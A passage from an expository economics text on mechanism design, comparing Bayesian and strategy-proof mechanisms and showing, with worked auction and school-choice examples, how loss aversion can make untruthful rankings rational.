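| 80 | 10 | Dana | −10 | 10 |
| 80 | 50 | Dana | 0 | 50 |

Dana's report does not affect what she pays Eli, so her choice depends only on the painting and the 25. If her value is 80, reporting 80 gets her the painting for certain, which is worth 80 to her. Reporting 20 gets her the painting half the time and 25 for certain, worth 65 in total. If her value is 20, reporting 20 is worth 35 to her and reporting 80 is worth 20. Eli also does best by reporting truthfully.

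The mechanism works because each participant's expected payoff, apart from payments she cannot influence, equals the expected value of the painting to whoever gets it. Truthful reports maximize that expected value.

The payment of 25 depends on the prior. If Dana thinks that Eli's value is 50 with probability *q*, then at a value of 80 she expects 80 from telling the truth and 80(1 − *q*) + 25 from reporting 20. Lying gives her the higher expected payoff if *q* is below 0.3125. At *q* = 0.25, she expects 85 from lying. If she lies and Eli's value turns out to be 50, he gets a painting worth 30 more to Dana than to him. An organiser who knew that Dana's estimate was 0.25 could restore truthfulness by cutting the payment to 12.50. Under the second-price rule, the truth is best for Dana whatever she believes about Eli, but the family loses the payment.

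Voluntary participation is another difficulty. If Eli's value is 10, he receives 10 and pays Dana 25 half the time, so he expects to lose 2.50. Here Dana can compensate him with a lump sum because she expects to gain much more. Such compensation doesn't always work when one person already owns the item. In 1983, Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that if a buyer's and a seller's values come independently from continuous, overlapping ranges, no Bayesian mechanism can be efficient, balance the budget and leave both willing to take part.

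### Using bets to extract the surplus

The prior can also help a seller leave the bidders with as little as possible. Suppose two bidders each value a painting at 10 or 20, with both values equally likely, and each bidder believes there is a 0.8 chance that the other's value matches her own. In a second-price auction, a low-value bidder gains nothing, while a high-value bidder gains 10 if her rival's value is low, so she expects to gain 2. The seller expects to receive 14, and the painting is worth 16 on average to the bidder who values it most.

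The seller would like to charge high-value bidders 2 more and low-value bidders nothing extra, but she can't tell them apart. She can exploit the difference in their beliefs with a bet that pays a bidder 1 if the rival reports 10 and costs the bidder 4 if the rival reports 20. The bet is fair for a low-value bidder, because 0.8 · 1 − 0.2 · 4 = 0. A high-value bidder expects to lose 3, because 0.2 · 1 − 0.8 · 4 = −3.

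The seller can require everyone who enters the auction to take two thirds of this bet. High-value bidders then expect to lose 2 on the bet, which is what they expect to gain in the auction, and low-value bidders still expect to break even. The seller gets the full 16 on average. Crémer and McLean developed this method in articles published in 1985 and 1988. In its Bayesian form, it works whenever no type's belief about the other bidders is a weighted average of other types' beliefs. If a type's belief were such an average, any bet that was fair to that type would be fair or favourable to at least one of the types in the average, so it could not penalise them all.

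A bidder's own report does not affect her bet, so truthful bidding is still a dominant strategy once she has entered. Her beliefs matter when she decides whether to enter. If a low-value bidder thinks the chance of a low-value rival is 0.7 instead of 0.8, she expects to lose a third of a unit on the bet. She expects no gain from the auction to offset this loss, so she stays out. If both bidders have low values and reason this way, the painting goes unsold.

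The seller can guard against such errors, but she gives up revenue to do so. Suppose she wants everyone to enter even if they underestimate the chance of a low rival by 0.1. If she kept the same bet, she would have to pay each bidder 1.33 to enter. If the prior is right, that leaves her with 13.33, less than a plain second-price auction would earn. She would do better to halve the bet and pay each bidder 0.17, which leaves her with 14.67.

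The bets also grow as the correlation weakens. If the chance of equal values were 0.55, a bidder competing for a painting worth at most 20 would have to accept a bet that pays 20.25 or costs 24.75. Few bidders would do this unless they were indifferent to risk and had plenty of money. If values were independent, all bidders would share the same belief about their rivals, so no bet could separate bidders with different values.

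Full extraction also requires a bidder's belief to reveal her value, an assumption that Neeman identified in 2004 and that Bergemann and Morris highlight. If some high-value bidders also thought their rival had a low value with probability 0.8, the bet would be fair to them too, and they would expect to keep a gain of 8 from the second-price auction.

### When dominance costs nothing

If values are independent, the designer may lose nothing by giving up the prior. A bidder with a value of 80 expects to gain 32 by reporting truthfully in the half-price auction described earlier, and the same amount in a second-price auction with the same prior. The two auctions also give equal expected gains at every other value, so the organiser can replace the first with the second without making anyone better or worse off on average.

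Manelli and Vincent showed in 2010 that a similar replacement exists for every Bayesian incentive compatible auction of a single object with independent private values. In *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (2013), Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues extended the result to social choices in general, including public projects and the sale of several goods. They assume that participants are risk-neutral, that each participant's private information is a single number independent of everyone else's, and that utility is linear in that number and in money. Under these assumptions, every Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism has a strategy-proof counterpart that gives every type of every participant the same expected utility and produces the same expected total surplus.

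The strategy-proof replacement need not choose the same outcomes. Suppose two bidders each have a low or a high value, with equal chances. If their reports agree, each gets the object with probability 1/2, and if they differ, each gets it with probability 1/4. Either report gives a bidder a chance of 3/8 on average, so suitable payments make the rule Bayesian incentive compatible. But against a low rival, a higher report cuts a bidder's chance from 1/2 to 1/4, so no payments can make truthful reporting a dominant strategy. Giving each bidder a chance of 3/8 in every case removes the drop and leaves the averages unchanged. Gershkov and colleagues prove the general result by choosing, from all the rules with the same average chances, the one with the smallest expected sum of squared chances. This rule can't contain any drops, because smoothing them out would make the sum smaller still.

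A designer who cares about particular outcomes may reject the strategy-proof replacement. In another of their examples, two firms compete for an innovation that would reduce their costs. Suppose each firm's cost reduction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A regulator withholds the innovation if the two reductions differ by more than 30, because the stronger firm could drive the weaker one out of the market. In the replacement, a firm's percentage chance of getting the innovation equals its cost reduction, capped at 30. If the reductions are 90 and 10, the stronger firm now gets the innovation 30% of the time, which is what the regulator wanted to prevent.

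The equivalence does not solve Dana and Eli's budget problem either, because it preserves total payments only on average. They could use the second-price rule if an outsider gave them 22.50 in advance in exchange for whatever the winner paid. The outsider would break even on average, but he would need the prior to know that 22.50 was a fair price.

Gershkov and colleagues also show that each of their main assumptions matters:

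| Assumption dropped | Example | Best Bayesian result | Best result without beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private values | Each bidder's value is her own signal plus twice her rival's | Surplus of 16.88 | Surplus of 16.50 |
| One-number types | Two units for sale, and bidders value the first and second differently | Revenue of 4.24 | Revenue of 4.22 |
| Linear utility | The two-unit auction, rewritten with one-number types and curved utility | Revenue of 4.24 | Revenue of 4.22 |

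In the first row, the last column refers to ex post incentive compatibility, because values there are not private. The losses are small, about 2% and 0.5%, but the examples were built to show that a gap exists, so they are weak evidence of its usual size. For correlated types, Gershkov and colleagues cite an example by Crémer and McLean in which a Bayesian mechanism extracts the whole surplus but no strategy-proof mechanism can.

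### Planning for the worst beliefs

A seller can therefore gain most from a prior when types are correlated, but her bets then depend on knowing what bidders believe. The worst-case defence of strategy-proof auctions described earlier applies to a seller who lacks this knowledge and plans for the worst beliefs. In *Foundations of Dominant-Strategy Mechanisms*, Chung and Ely (2007) also proved the stronger result that, if the distribution of values is regular, there is a set of beliefs under which no auction earns more than the best strategy-proof one.

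*Essays on Mechanism Design* (Li, 2017) gives a formula for constructing such beliefs, which we can apply to the two bidders, who each have a value of 10 or 20. High-value bidders still think their rival is low with probability 0.2, but low-value bidders now think the probability is 0.5. A bet that pays 1 if the rival is low and costs 1 if the rival is high is then fair to a low-value bidder, while a high-value bidder expects to lose 0.6 on it. The seller still thinks a low-value bidder's rival is low with probability 0.8, so she expects to lose 0.6 to each low-value bidder. She expects to gain 0.6 from each high-value bidder, and the two types are equally common, so she expects to earn nothing from the bet overall.

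In *On the Foundations of Ex Post Incentive Compatible Mechanisms*, Yamashita and Zhu (2018) extend this defence to some cases where bidders have information about one another's values. They find similar support for ex post incentive compatibility if the interdependence is only "cardinal", which roughly means that what others know may change how much a bidder is willing to pay, but not how her own possible types rank.

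Another worst-case argument concerns a seller who is unsure how values are distributed. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) compares the highest revenue that a strategy-proof auction can guarantee across all the distributions she considers possible with a benchmark, the revenue that the best Bayesian auction would earn under the least favourable of these distributions if she knew it. No mechanism with voluntary participation can guarantee more than this benchmark. The paper finds settings in which second-price auctions guarantee that much, although they can collect less than a high-value bidder would pay when that bidder faces weak competition.

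Börgers objected in 2017 that the worst-case criterion is too weak. For any strategy-proof mechanism, he constructed another that never earns the seller less and sometimes earns her more, by letting participants bet against each other for a small fee. Suppose one bidder thinks there is a 70% chance that a third bidder will report a high value, and another thinks it is 40%. If each bets 10 on the report and pays a fee of 1, the first expects to gain 3 and the second 1. The seller collects 2 whoever wins. If participants agree, they don't bet, so both mechanisms have the same worst case and the criterion ranks them equally.

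Li notes that this argument fails if participants can arrange the bets without the seller. It also fails if the seller considers only beliefs that give participants no reason to bet against each other, as when they all start from a common prior.

The worst-case criterion can also fail to distinguish between two strategy-proof auctions. Börgers, Li and Wang (2024), in *Undominated Mechanisms*, consider two bidders whose values are each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, with an unknown correlation. Among standard strategy-proof auctions, a second-price auction with a random reserve price between 0 and 75 has the highest worst-case revenue. If both bidders value the object at 30, this auction sells it 40% of the time. A modified auction sells it 80% of the time at the same price, remains strategy-proof and changes nothing when the values differ. The modified auction never earns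 less, and it earns more if ties have a positive probability.

Chen and Li (2018), in *Revisiting the foundations of dominant-strategy mechanisms*, show that Chung and Ely's defence can fail outside the standard auction. Under a regularity condition, it still holds if the lies each participant is only just deterred from telling follow the same pattern whatever the others report and whichever strategy-proof allocation rule the designer uses. Without such a pattern, a mechanism in which participants report their beliefs may do better whatever those beliefs are.

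In their main example, which uses numbers from Li's thesis, a broker deals with two traders who each own half a unit of a good. The first trader values a whole unit at 18 or 38, and the second at 10 or 30, so either could be the buyer. The broker assigns probability 3/8 to both values being low, 3/8 to both being high, and 1/8 to each mixed case. Her best strategy-proof mechanism earns 3 on average.

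The difficulty arises when a second trader has a value of 10. If the first trader's value is 38, she could claim a value of 30 and sell her half unit for 15. The mechanism therefore has to pay her 15 for telling the truth, and the broker loses 6 on the deal. If the first trader's value is 18, the same claim would hurt her, because she would have to pay 15 for a half unit worth only 5 to her.

The broker can instead let this trader choose between selling her half unit for 5, which leaves her no better or worse off, and being treated as if her value were 30. With the second option, she gains 10 if the first trader's value is 38 and loses 10 if it is 18, so she takes it if she thinks 38 is more likely. The broker earns at least 4 in every case, without knowing what the trader believes. This reply is harder to dismiss than the one about side bets, because the mechanism beats the best strategy-proof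 one even under the worst beliefs.

Some mechanisms also need only simple beliefs. Börgers and Li (2018) study mechanisms in which participants need beliefs about what others want, and can assume that others act rationally, but don't need beliefs about what others believe. Suppose a seller may ask any price up to a cap of 50, and the buyer then accepts or refuses. The buyer needs no beliefs. A seller who values the item at 10 and thinks the buyer's value is 30 with probability 0.6 and 60 with probability 0.4 expects to gain 16 by asking 50 and 20 by asking 30. She therefore asks 30, which the buyer accepts at either value. A fixed price of 50 would be strategy-proof, but a buyer with a value of 30 would refuse it. Any sale that would happen at the fixed price also happens under the cap, because a buyer willing to pay 50 also accepts any lower price.

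### Beliefs that are slightly wrong

The worst-case argument allows for any beliefs, but a designer may only fear that her estimate is slightly wrong. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, study this case by giving each type a set of possible beliefs and requiring truthful reporting to be best under all of them. In their leading example, the set contains every belief that gives weight 1 − ε to the original estimate and ε to any other distribution. The requirement is ordinary Bayesian incentive compatibility at ε = 0 and ex post incentive compatibility at ε = 1.

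Lopomo and colleagues find that even a small ε may rule out much of what Bayesian mechanisms can do. They assume that values vary continuously and that types with similar values share a rich enough set of beliefs. If a higher report never lowers a participant's chance of getting the item, whatever the others report, any mechanism that meets their requirement must be ex post incentive compatible. This holds for every ε above zero.

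The half-price auction shows why. Under the flat prior, a bidder with a value of 80 maximizes her expected gain by reporting 80, but a report slightly above or below that lowers the gain very little. A small change in her beliefs can therefore make a tiny lie profitable. If she assigns a 1% probability to her rival reporting 0 and otherwise keeps the flat prior, her best report falls to about 79.5.

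Small errors also affect how much surplus a seller can extract. Lopomo and colleagues show that she can still extract nearly all of it, in a robust sense, if different types have distinct enough sets of beliefs. But if similar types share a rich enough set of beliefs, she can do no better than offer everyone the same contract.

These results require exact truthfulness, which may be more than a designer needs. The bidder who lowers her report to 79.5 raises her expected gain by only about 0.001, and many people would not bother to misreport for that. The results also depend on values varying continuously. Dana and Eli each have only two possible values, so their mechanism can tolerate some change in beliefs. Under the original prior, when Dana's value is 80, she expects to gain 15 more from telling the truth than from lying. She stays truthful for any ε up to 0.375, even if she puts all of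 that weight on Eli's value being 10.

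## The assumption about preferences on which the irrelevance of beliefs rests

Strategy-proofness compares outcomes separately for each list of the others' reports. But a participant who doesn't know those reports has to compare lotteries, because each report she could submit gives her a lottery over outcomes.

The earlier proof that beliefs don't matter assumes that people maximize expected utility. For such people, if telling the truth does at least as well as lying whatever others report, it also does at least as well on average. People who rank lotteries in some other way may still prefer the lottery they get by lying. They can then have a reason to lie even in a strategy-proof mechanism, and their best report can depend on what they think others will do.

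### What dominance achieves without expected utility

In many mechanisms, a much weaker assumption is enough. Suppose an applicant prefers West to East, and East to no place. She thinks there is a 0.1 probability that both schools are attainable, 0.2 that only West is, 0.3 that only East is, and 0.4 that neither is. If she ranks West first, she has a 0.3 chance of West and a 0.3 chance of East. If she ranks East first, she has a 0.2 chance of West and a 0.4 chance of East. Both lists give her a 0.6 chance of a place, but the truthful one gives her a better chance of West.

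The truthful lottery *first-order stochastically dominates* the other, meaning that for every level of value, it gives at least as high a chance of reaching that level, and for some level it gives a higher chance.

A strategy-proof ranking mechanism always produces this pattern. The truth never gets the applicant a worse outcome than a lie would, so whenever a lie would get her an outcome at or above any given level of value, the truth would too. Under any belief, the truth is therefore at least as likely as the lie to reach each level, and the two lotteries may be identical.

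Anyone who respects dominance can therefore report truthfully, regardless of her beliefs about the others. She doesn't need to know how much more she likes West than East, and she can be extremely averse to risk. She can even misjudge or distort probabilities, as long as she still prefers a higher chance of reaching a given level to a lower one.

The argument assumes that the outcome is certain once all the reports are known. It still applies to serial dictatorship with a random order, because truthful ranking is best under every possible order, and an applicant can treat the order as one more thing she doesn't know. The argument also assumes that outcomes have a single dimension of value. School places meet this condition if each place is simply better or worse than another. Auctions are less clear, because a bidder may not combine what she gets and what she pays into a single value.

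### Prizes that are themselves lotteries

Suppose the item for sale in a second-price auction is a ticket that pays 100 with probability 1/2 and nothing otherwise. Even a bidder who knows every bid is unsure what she will end up with. Karni and Safra (1988), in *Ascending Bid Auctions with Behaviorally Consistent Bidders*, define the value of such a ticket as the price at which a bidder is indifferent between buying it and keeping her money. If she knew the highest rival bid, she would want to buy whenever it was below this value. Bidding her value is therefore a best response to every rival bid.

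It may stop being a best response when she doesn't know the rival's bid. Whether it does depends on the *independence axiom*, the part of expected utility theory that makes utility linear in probabilities. According to this axiom, someone who prefers one lottery to another still prefers it when both are mixed with a third in the same proportions.

A bidder who values lotteries as follows violates the axiom. She starts from the lottery's worst outcome and, for each step up to the next outcome, adds the size of the step times the square of her chance of getting at least that far. She is a pessimist, but she respects dominance, because a higher chance of reaching any level raises the total. She values the ticket at 100 · 0.5² = 25.

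Suppose she thinks her only rival is equally likely to bid 20 or 90. If she bids 25, she buys the ticket for 20 half the time, so overall she has a 1/4 chance of gaining 80, a 1/4 chance of losing 20, and a 1/2 chance of breaking even. She values this lottery at −20 + 20 · 0.75² + 80 · 0.25² = −3.75, so she would rather bid below 20 and stay out. Yet if she knew that the rival had bid 20, she would value the purchase at −20 + 100 · 0.5² = 5 and want to win. Her best bid now depends on her belief about the rival, and she should bid 25 only if she thinks there is more than an 80% chance that the rival will bid 20.

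Karni and Safra (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency, Revelations in Auctions and the Structure of Preferences*, showed that in second-price auctions with independent private values, bidders bid their value if and only if they maximise expected utility. Neilson (1994), in *2nd Price Auctions Without Expected Utility*, found that when the prize is risky, bidders who maximise expected utility can ignore the number of rivals and the reserve price, but both can matter to other bidders.

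In ascending auctions, where the price rises until only one bidder remains, beliefs are irrelevant for a wider group of bidders. Karni and Safra (1988) consider bidders who decide afresh at each price whether to stay in. If such a bidder always ranks a mixture of two lotteries between the two, she stays in until the price reaches her value, whatever the others do. This property of her preferences, called *betweenness*, is weaker than independence.

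Phade and Anantharam (2021), in *Mechanism Design for Cumulative Prospect Theoretic Agents*, give the two kinds of optimality separate names. A *dominant* strategy is a best response to every list of the others' reports, and a *belief-dominant* strategy is a best response to every belief about those reports. Under expected utility, a strategy with either property also has the other. Phade and Anantharam instead study people who follow *cumulative prospect theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992). These people distort probabilities and weigh gains differently from losses.

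In one example, a participant who reports truthfully gets one of two lotteries, depending on what the other participant reports. The first pays 4.60 or 0 with equal chances, and the second pays 3.30 or 1 with equal chances. If she lies, she gets 1.99 for certain. She treats a 0.5 chance of the better prize as if it were only 0.435, so she values each lottery at 2, and truthful reporting is a dominant strategy. But if she thinks the other participant's two reports are equally likely, truthful reporting gives her a lottery over four prizes. She values that lottery at only 1.985, which is less than 1.99, so she should lie.

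The revelation principle can also fail for such people. Phade and Anantharam recover a version of it by having the organiser send each participant a private, randomly chosen message before she reports.

All these examples use risky prizes. Cumulative prospect theory respects dominance, so someone who followed it would still rank schools truthfully if she knew what a place at each school was worth to her. In practice, a family may be unsure how well a school will suit their child, which makes a place there a little like the lottery ticket.

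### Expectations as a reference point

When the prizes themselves involve no uncertainty, truthful ranking can fail to be the best choice only for someone who sometimes rejects a dominating lottery, one that adds a chance of something better without adding any risk of something worse. Rejecting it seems odd, but a person might do so to avoid disappointment.

*A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2006) gave the standard account of how expectations could have this effect. People with *reference-dependent preferences* feel an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point. Earlier work, following Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 prospect theory, mostly used the status quo as the reference point, but Kőszegi and Rabin used what the person recently expected. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and gets $50,000 feels a loss, even if she used to earn less.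 If losses also weigh more than equal gains, economists call this *expectations-based loss aversion*.

The 2006 model lets people feel gains and losses separately in different goods and in money, but one dimension is enough for school places. Let *v* be the value of the place an applicant gets and *w* the value of the place she expected. In the simplest version, her utility is

*v* + η(*v* − *w*) if *v* ≥ *w*, and *v* + ηλ(*v* − *w*) if *v* < *w*.

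The first term is the ordinary value of the place. The number η is the weight she puts on gains, and a loss weighs λ times as much as an equal gain, where λ is greater than 1.

Her expectation may be a lottery. She then compares what she gets with each outcome she might have got, weighting each comparison by that outcome's probability. Suppose she expected either 0 or 100 with equal chances, and gets 50. If η = 1 and λ = 3, the comparison with 0 adds 25 to her utility and the comparison with 100 subtracts 75. Her total utility is 50 + 25 − 75 = 0, although she got the average of what she expected.

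### The cost of uncertainty

A year later, Kőszegi and Rabin's *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* extended the model to decisions that people make long before they learn the outcome. By the time the outcome arrives, the person has come to expect the lottery she chose, so the lottery she faces is also the one she compares the outcome with.

Let *f*ᵢ be the probability of outcome *i* and *v*ᵢ its value, and take two outcomes with *v*ᵢ > *v*ⱼ. With probability *f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ, she gets the better outcome and compares it with the worse one, which adds η(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ). With the same probability, she gets the worse outcome and compares it with the better one, which subtracts ηλ(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ). Together, the two comparisons contribute −η(λ − 1)*f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ). Adding up all the pairs gives

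Expected utility = Σ *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ − Λ Σ *f*ᵢ*f*ⱼ(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ), with Λ = η(λ − 1),

where the second sum includes each pair of outcomes once, with the better outcome as *i*. Meisner and von Wangenheim (2022), in *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms*, derive this formula for school applicants and call Λ the *loss dominance*. The first sum is the average value of the lottery. The second, multiplied by Λ, is a cost of uncertainty.

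Suppose an applicant is guaranteed a place at a school worth 30 to her and has a 0.1 chance of admission to one worth 100. If she ranks the better school first, the average value is 37. The only pair of outcomes contributes 0.1 · 0.9 · 70 = 6.3, so her expected utility is 37 − 6.3Λ. If she ranks the guaranteed school first, she gets 30. The lottery from truthful ranking dominates the guaranteed school, but she prefers the guaranteed school if Λ exceeds 7/6.3, or about 1.11.

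This threshold does not depend on the value of the better school. Kőszegi and Rabin show that adding a chance *p* of an extra gain *g* to a sure amount changes expected utility by *pg*[1 − (1 − *p*)Λ]. The sign of this change depends only on whether Λ is above 1/(1 − *p*). The table shows the applicant's expected utility from the truthful list. Where it is below 30, she does better by ranking the sure school first.

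| Chance at the better school | Λ = 0 | Λ = 1 | Λ = 1.5 | Λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37 | 30.7 | 27.55 | 24.4 |
| 0.3 | 51 | 36.3 | 28.95 | 21.6 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 47.5 | 38.75 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 93 | 86.7 | 83.55 | 80.4 |

At Λ = 2, raising her chance of getting the better school from 0.1 to 0.3 makes her worse off. She gets it more often, but missing it hurts more because she had more reason to hope for it. Kőszegi and Rabin mention a similar suggestion by Frederick and Loewenstein that a small chance of release may make a prisoner worse off, because it makes staying in prison harder to bear.

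Direct evidence that people reject dominating lotteries is mixed. In 2006, Gneezy, List and Wu found that people valued some risky prospects below their worst possible outcome, but Meisner and von Wangenheim cite later work by Rydval and colleagues suggesting that this result does not replicate.

The formula also assumes that the feeling of loss grows in proportion to the loss. Kőszegi and Rabin think it more realistic that each extra unit of loss hurts less than the one before. An applicant who misses a school worth 1,000 would then feel less than ten times as bad as one who misses a school worth 100, and a good enough school could lead her to report her preferences truthfully after all.

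### Why the threshold is 1

For any Λ above 1, some chance *p* is small enough to make the applicant prefer the sure school. Masatlioglu and Raymond (2016), in *A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence*, proved that 1 is the exact limit for all lotteries, including those with many outcomes. They set η = 1 and found that people who evaluate lotteries this way respect dominance if and only if λ is between 0 and 2, which for a loss-averse person means that Λ is at most 1.

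One way to see why is to imagine drawing twice, independently, from the same lottery. The sum over pairs in the utility formula is half the average gap between the two draws. The worse draw is also half the gap below the midpoint of the two. The formula therefore equals

(1 − Λ) · (average value of one draw) + Λ · (average value of the worse of two draws).

A dominating lottery is at least as good on both averages. If Λ is between 0 and 1, neither weight is negative, so the dominating lottery can't come out worse. If Λ is above 1, a higher average value of one draw counts against a lottery. A small chance *p* of a better school raises that average in proportion to *p*, but raises the average of the worse draw only in proportion to *p*², because both draws have to give the better school. When *p* is small enough, the negative effect of the first increase is larger than the positive effect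 of the second.

At Λ = 1, only the worse of the two draws counts. The chance that both reach a given level is the square of the chance that one does, the same rule the pessimistic bidder used to value the lottery ticket. Masatlioglu and Raymond prove more generally that when Λ is between 0 and 1, a loss-averse person makes the same choices as someone who feels no gains or losses but gives too much weight to bad outcomes. She would rank sure school places truthfully, but she might not bid her value for a risky prize.

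The result changes if people do not feel gains and losses in proportion to their size. If these feelings follow a square-root curve, which is very steep for small differences, any degree of loss aversion leads a person to reject some dominating lottery.

It is hard to tell how many people have a Λ above 1. Meisner and von Wangenheim cite a 2021 meta-analysis by Brown and co-authors that covers more than 150 articles. The average estimate of λ was between 1.8 and 2.1, and about 38% of more than 600 estimates were above 2. If η = 1, as Meisner and von Wangenheim assume, the average Λ is between 0.8 and 1.1, close to the threshold of 1.

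But experiments may not measure λ directly, because a person's reaction to a loss includes the ordinary value of what she lost as well as the feeling of loss. Kőszegi and Rabin therefore compare total sensitivity to losses, 1 + ηλ, with total sensitivity to gains, 1 + η. If the first is twice the second, Λ equals 1 + η, which is always above 1. So the finding that losses weigh about twice as much as gains can place a typical person at the threshold or well above it, depending on what the experiment measured.

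### A reference point that stays fixed

An untruthful list can help the applicant only because it changes what she expects. Suppose instead that her reference point is already fixed when she chooses her list. It could be the status quo, or a lottery she has been expecting for months. Let *h*(*v*) be her utility from a place worth *v*, including the gains and losses she feels relative to this reference point. If *v* rises by one unit, *h* rises by one from the place's ordinary value, plus between η and ηλ from the change in her feelings of gain and loss. So *h* always increases with *v*.

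Because the reference point doesn't depend on her list, her expected utility from a list is Σ *f*ᵢ*h*(*v*ᵢ), which is ordinary expected utility with *h* as the utility function. Whatever the others report, a truthful list gets her at least as high a *v* as any other list, and therefore at least as high an *h*. So the truthful list is best on average under any belief and for any Λ. A different reference point would give a different *h*, but *h* would still increase with *v*.

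For the two-school example, the table gives the applicant's expected utility when her chance at the better school is 0.1, η = 1 and λ = 3, so that Λ = 2.

| What she compares the outcome with | Truthful list | Sure school first |
|---|---|---|
| The sure school | 44 | 30 |
| The lottery from the truthful list | 24.4 | 9 |
| The lottery from whichever list she submits | 24.4 | 30 |

The truthful list is better in the first two rows, where the reference point is fixed, and worse in the third, where it changes with the list. Kőszegi and Rabin define an equilibrium concept for each case. In a *choice-acclimating personal equilibrium*, a person makes the choice that is best when the lottery it produces also becomes her reference point. Under this concept, the applicant compares the entries in the third row and ranks the sure school first.

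In an *unacclimating personal equilibrium*, she makes a choice that is best given that she already expected to make it. Ranking the sure school first is not an equilibrium, because if she expected 30, she would get 44 by switching to the truthful list. The truthful list is an equilibrium, because if she expected the lottery it produces, she would get only 9 by switching. She ends up with 24.4, although she would have had 30 if she could have committed to the sure school in advance and got used to the idea.

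According to Kőszegi and Rabin, the unacclimating concept suits decisions that people make shortly before the outcome, such as whether to insure a rental car, and the choice-acclimating concept suits those they commit to long in advance, such as most other insurance purchases. School applicants usually wait weeks or months for their results, so the choice-acclimating concept seems to fit them better. But Kőszegi and Rabin admit that their theory doesn't specify how long new expectations take to become the reference point.

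Meisner and von Wangenheim use the choice-acclimating concept partly because an applicant commits to a lottery when she submits her list. They also argue that only this concept can explain untruthful lists in a strategy-proof mechanism. The second reason is weak, since applicants might submit such lists for reasons unrelated to disappointment. Kőszegi and Rabin give another reason to doubt the concept, which is that people may not foresee that hoping for a gain will make it more painful to miss. An applicant who overlooked this would have no reason to lower her hopes, and would rank the better school first.

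### When a truthful ranking stops being best

Disappointment can make an untruthful list worthwhile in a ranking mechanism only if five conditions all hold. The applicant must be unsure which place a truthful list would get her. If she knew everyone's reports and priorities, the truthful list would lead to one known place, and uncertainty could not make her worse off. The uncertainty must also last. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, a coin flip that a person sees as soon as she has chosen causes no disappointment, because her expectations have not had time to adjust.

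Her own list must also set her reference point, and her Λ must be above 1. Her chance of getting into her favourite school must be low. If she is choosing between a school she is sure to get into and one she likes better, that chance must be below 1 − 1/Λ, which is 1/3 at Λ = 1.5 and 1/2 at Λ = 2. Meisner and von Wangenheim prove related bounds for larger numbers of schools.

The applicant has to estimate her own chance at the better school, and her estimate depends on what she thinks other applicants want and will report. Take two applicants who both have a Λ of 1.5, value the two schools at 100 and 30, and have the same priorities. The truthful list is worth 32.8 to the one who thinks her chance at the better school is 0.4, so she should submit it, but only 28.95 to the one who thinks her chance is 0.3, who should rank the sure school first because it is worth 30.

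## The case that beliefs return: applicants who want to avoid disappointment

In 2019, Chen and Pereyra linked Mexican school-choice records to survey answers and found that 22% of students had not ranked their favourite school first. Meisner (2021) points out in *Report-Dependent Utility and Strategy-Proofness* that 23% of these students would have got into that school if they had ranked it first.

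Two groups of economists have argued that such lists can be deliberate. Meisner and von Wangenheim apply the model of loss aversion from the previous section to school choice and find that an untruthful list can be strictly better for an applicant than the truthful one. Dreyfuss, Heffetz and Rabin (2022), in *Expectations-Based Loss Aversion May Help Explain Seemingly Dominated Choices in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, argue more cautiously that passing up small chances of good outcomes "may be partly intentional". In both accounts, applicants understand the rules but lower their hopes because they expect to feel a rejection as a loss.

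### How attainability sums up an applicant's beliefs

An applicant may have beliefs about hundreds of rivals, their tastes, their priorities and the mistakes they make. Meisner and von Wangenheim reduce these beliefs to an *attainability distribution*, which assigns a probability to each set of schools that might be attainable for her. With two schools, West and East, it consists of four probabilities: that both are attainable, that only West is, that only East is, and that neither is.

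The reduction works because a strategy-proof mechanism always gives an applicant the highest attainable school on her list, where a school is attainable if she would get it by ranking it first. If the mechanism gave her a school below an attainable one, and the list were her true ranking, she could gain by moving the attainable school to the top. If it gave her an unattainable school, and that school were her true favourite, she could gain by submitting this list instead of her true ranking. Strategy-proofness rules out both cases.

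An applicant's chance of getting a particular school is therefore the probability that it is attainable and no school above it on her list is. If she cares only about the resulting lottery, she needs no other information about her rivals. Two such applicants face the same decision if they arrive at the same four probabilities, even if one expects a few strong rivals and the other expects many weak ones.

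The distribution also reflects priorities, the number of seats, random draws and the mechanism itself. Meisner works through a textbook example with four students and three schools. One student can attain two of the schools under deferred acceptance, but only one if she chooses last in a serial dictatorship, even though her rivals submit the same lists in both cases.

### Three students and two schools

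In Meisner and von Wangenheim's example, three students compete for two schools with one seat each. We can call the schools West and East, and one of the students Ida. She values West at 100, East at 30 and no place at 0. Both schools use the same priority scores, and Ida knows hers is 1/4. Suppose she thinks each rival's score is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, each rival prefers West with probability 0.95, and both rivals will report their preferences truthfully.

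Both rivals score below her with probability 1/16, which makes both schools attainable. Both score above her with probability 9/16, which makes neither school attainable. In the remaining 6/16 of cases, exactly one rival scores above her, and that rival takes a seat at West 95% of the time and at East otherwise. Both schools are therefore attainable with probability 10/160, only West with 3/160, only East with 57/160, and neither with 90/160.

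If Ida ranks West first, she gets West whenever it is attainable, so her chance of West is 13/160. If she swaps the schools, she gets West only when East is unattainable, and her chance of West falls to 3/160. The swap moves a 10/160 chance from West to East and leaves her chance of getting no place unchanged. The table gives the average value of each list and its cost of uncertainty, using the formula from the previous section.

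| Ida's list | Chance of West | Chance of East | Chance of no place | Average value | Cost of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West, East (truthful) | 13/160 | 57/160 | 90/160 | 18.81 | 12.61Λ |
| East, West | 3/160 | 67/160 | 90/160 | 14.44 | 8.67Λ |
| East only | 0 | 67/160 | 93/160 | 12.56 | 7.30Λ |
| Empty list | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The swap lowers the average by 4.375 and the penalty for uncertainty by 3.9375Λ, so it is worthwhile once Λ exceeds 10/9, or about 1.11. Dropping West becomes best at a Λ of about 1.37, because she would then rather give up even a 3/160 chance of West than hope for it. Above about 1.72, she does best to submit an empty list.

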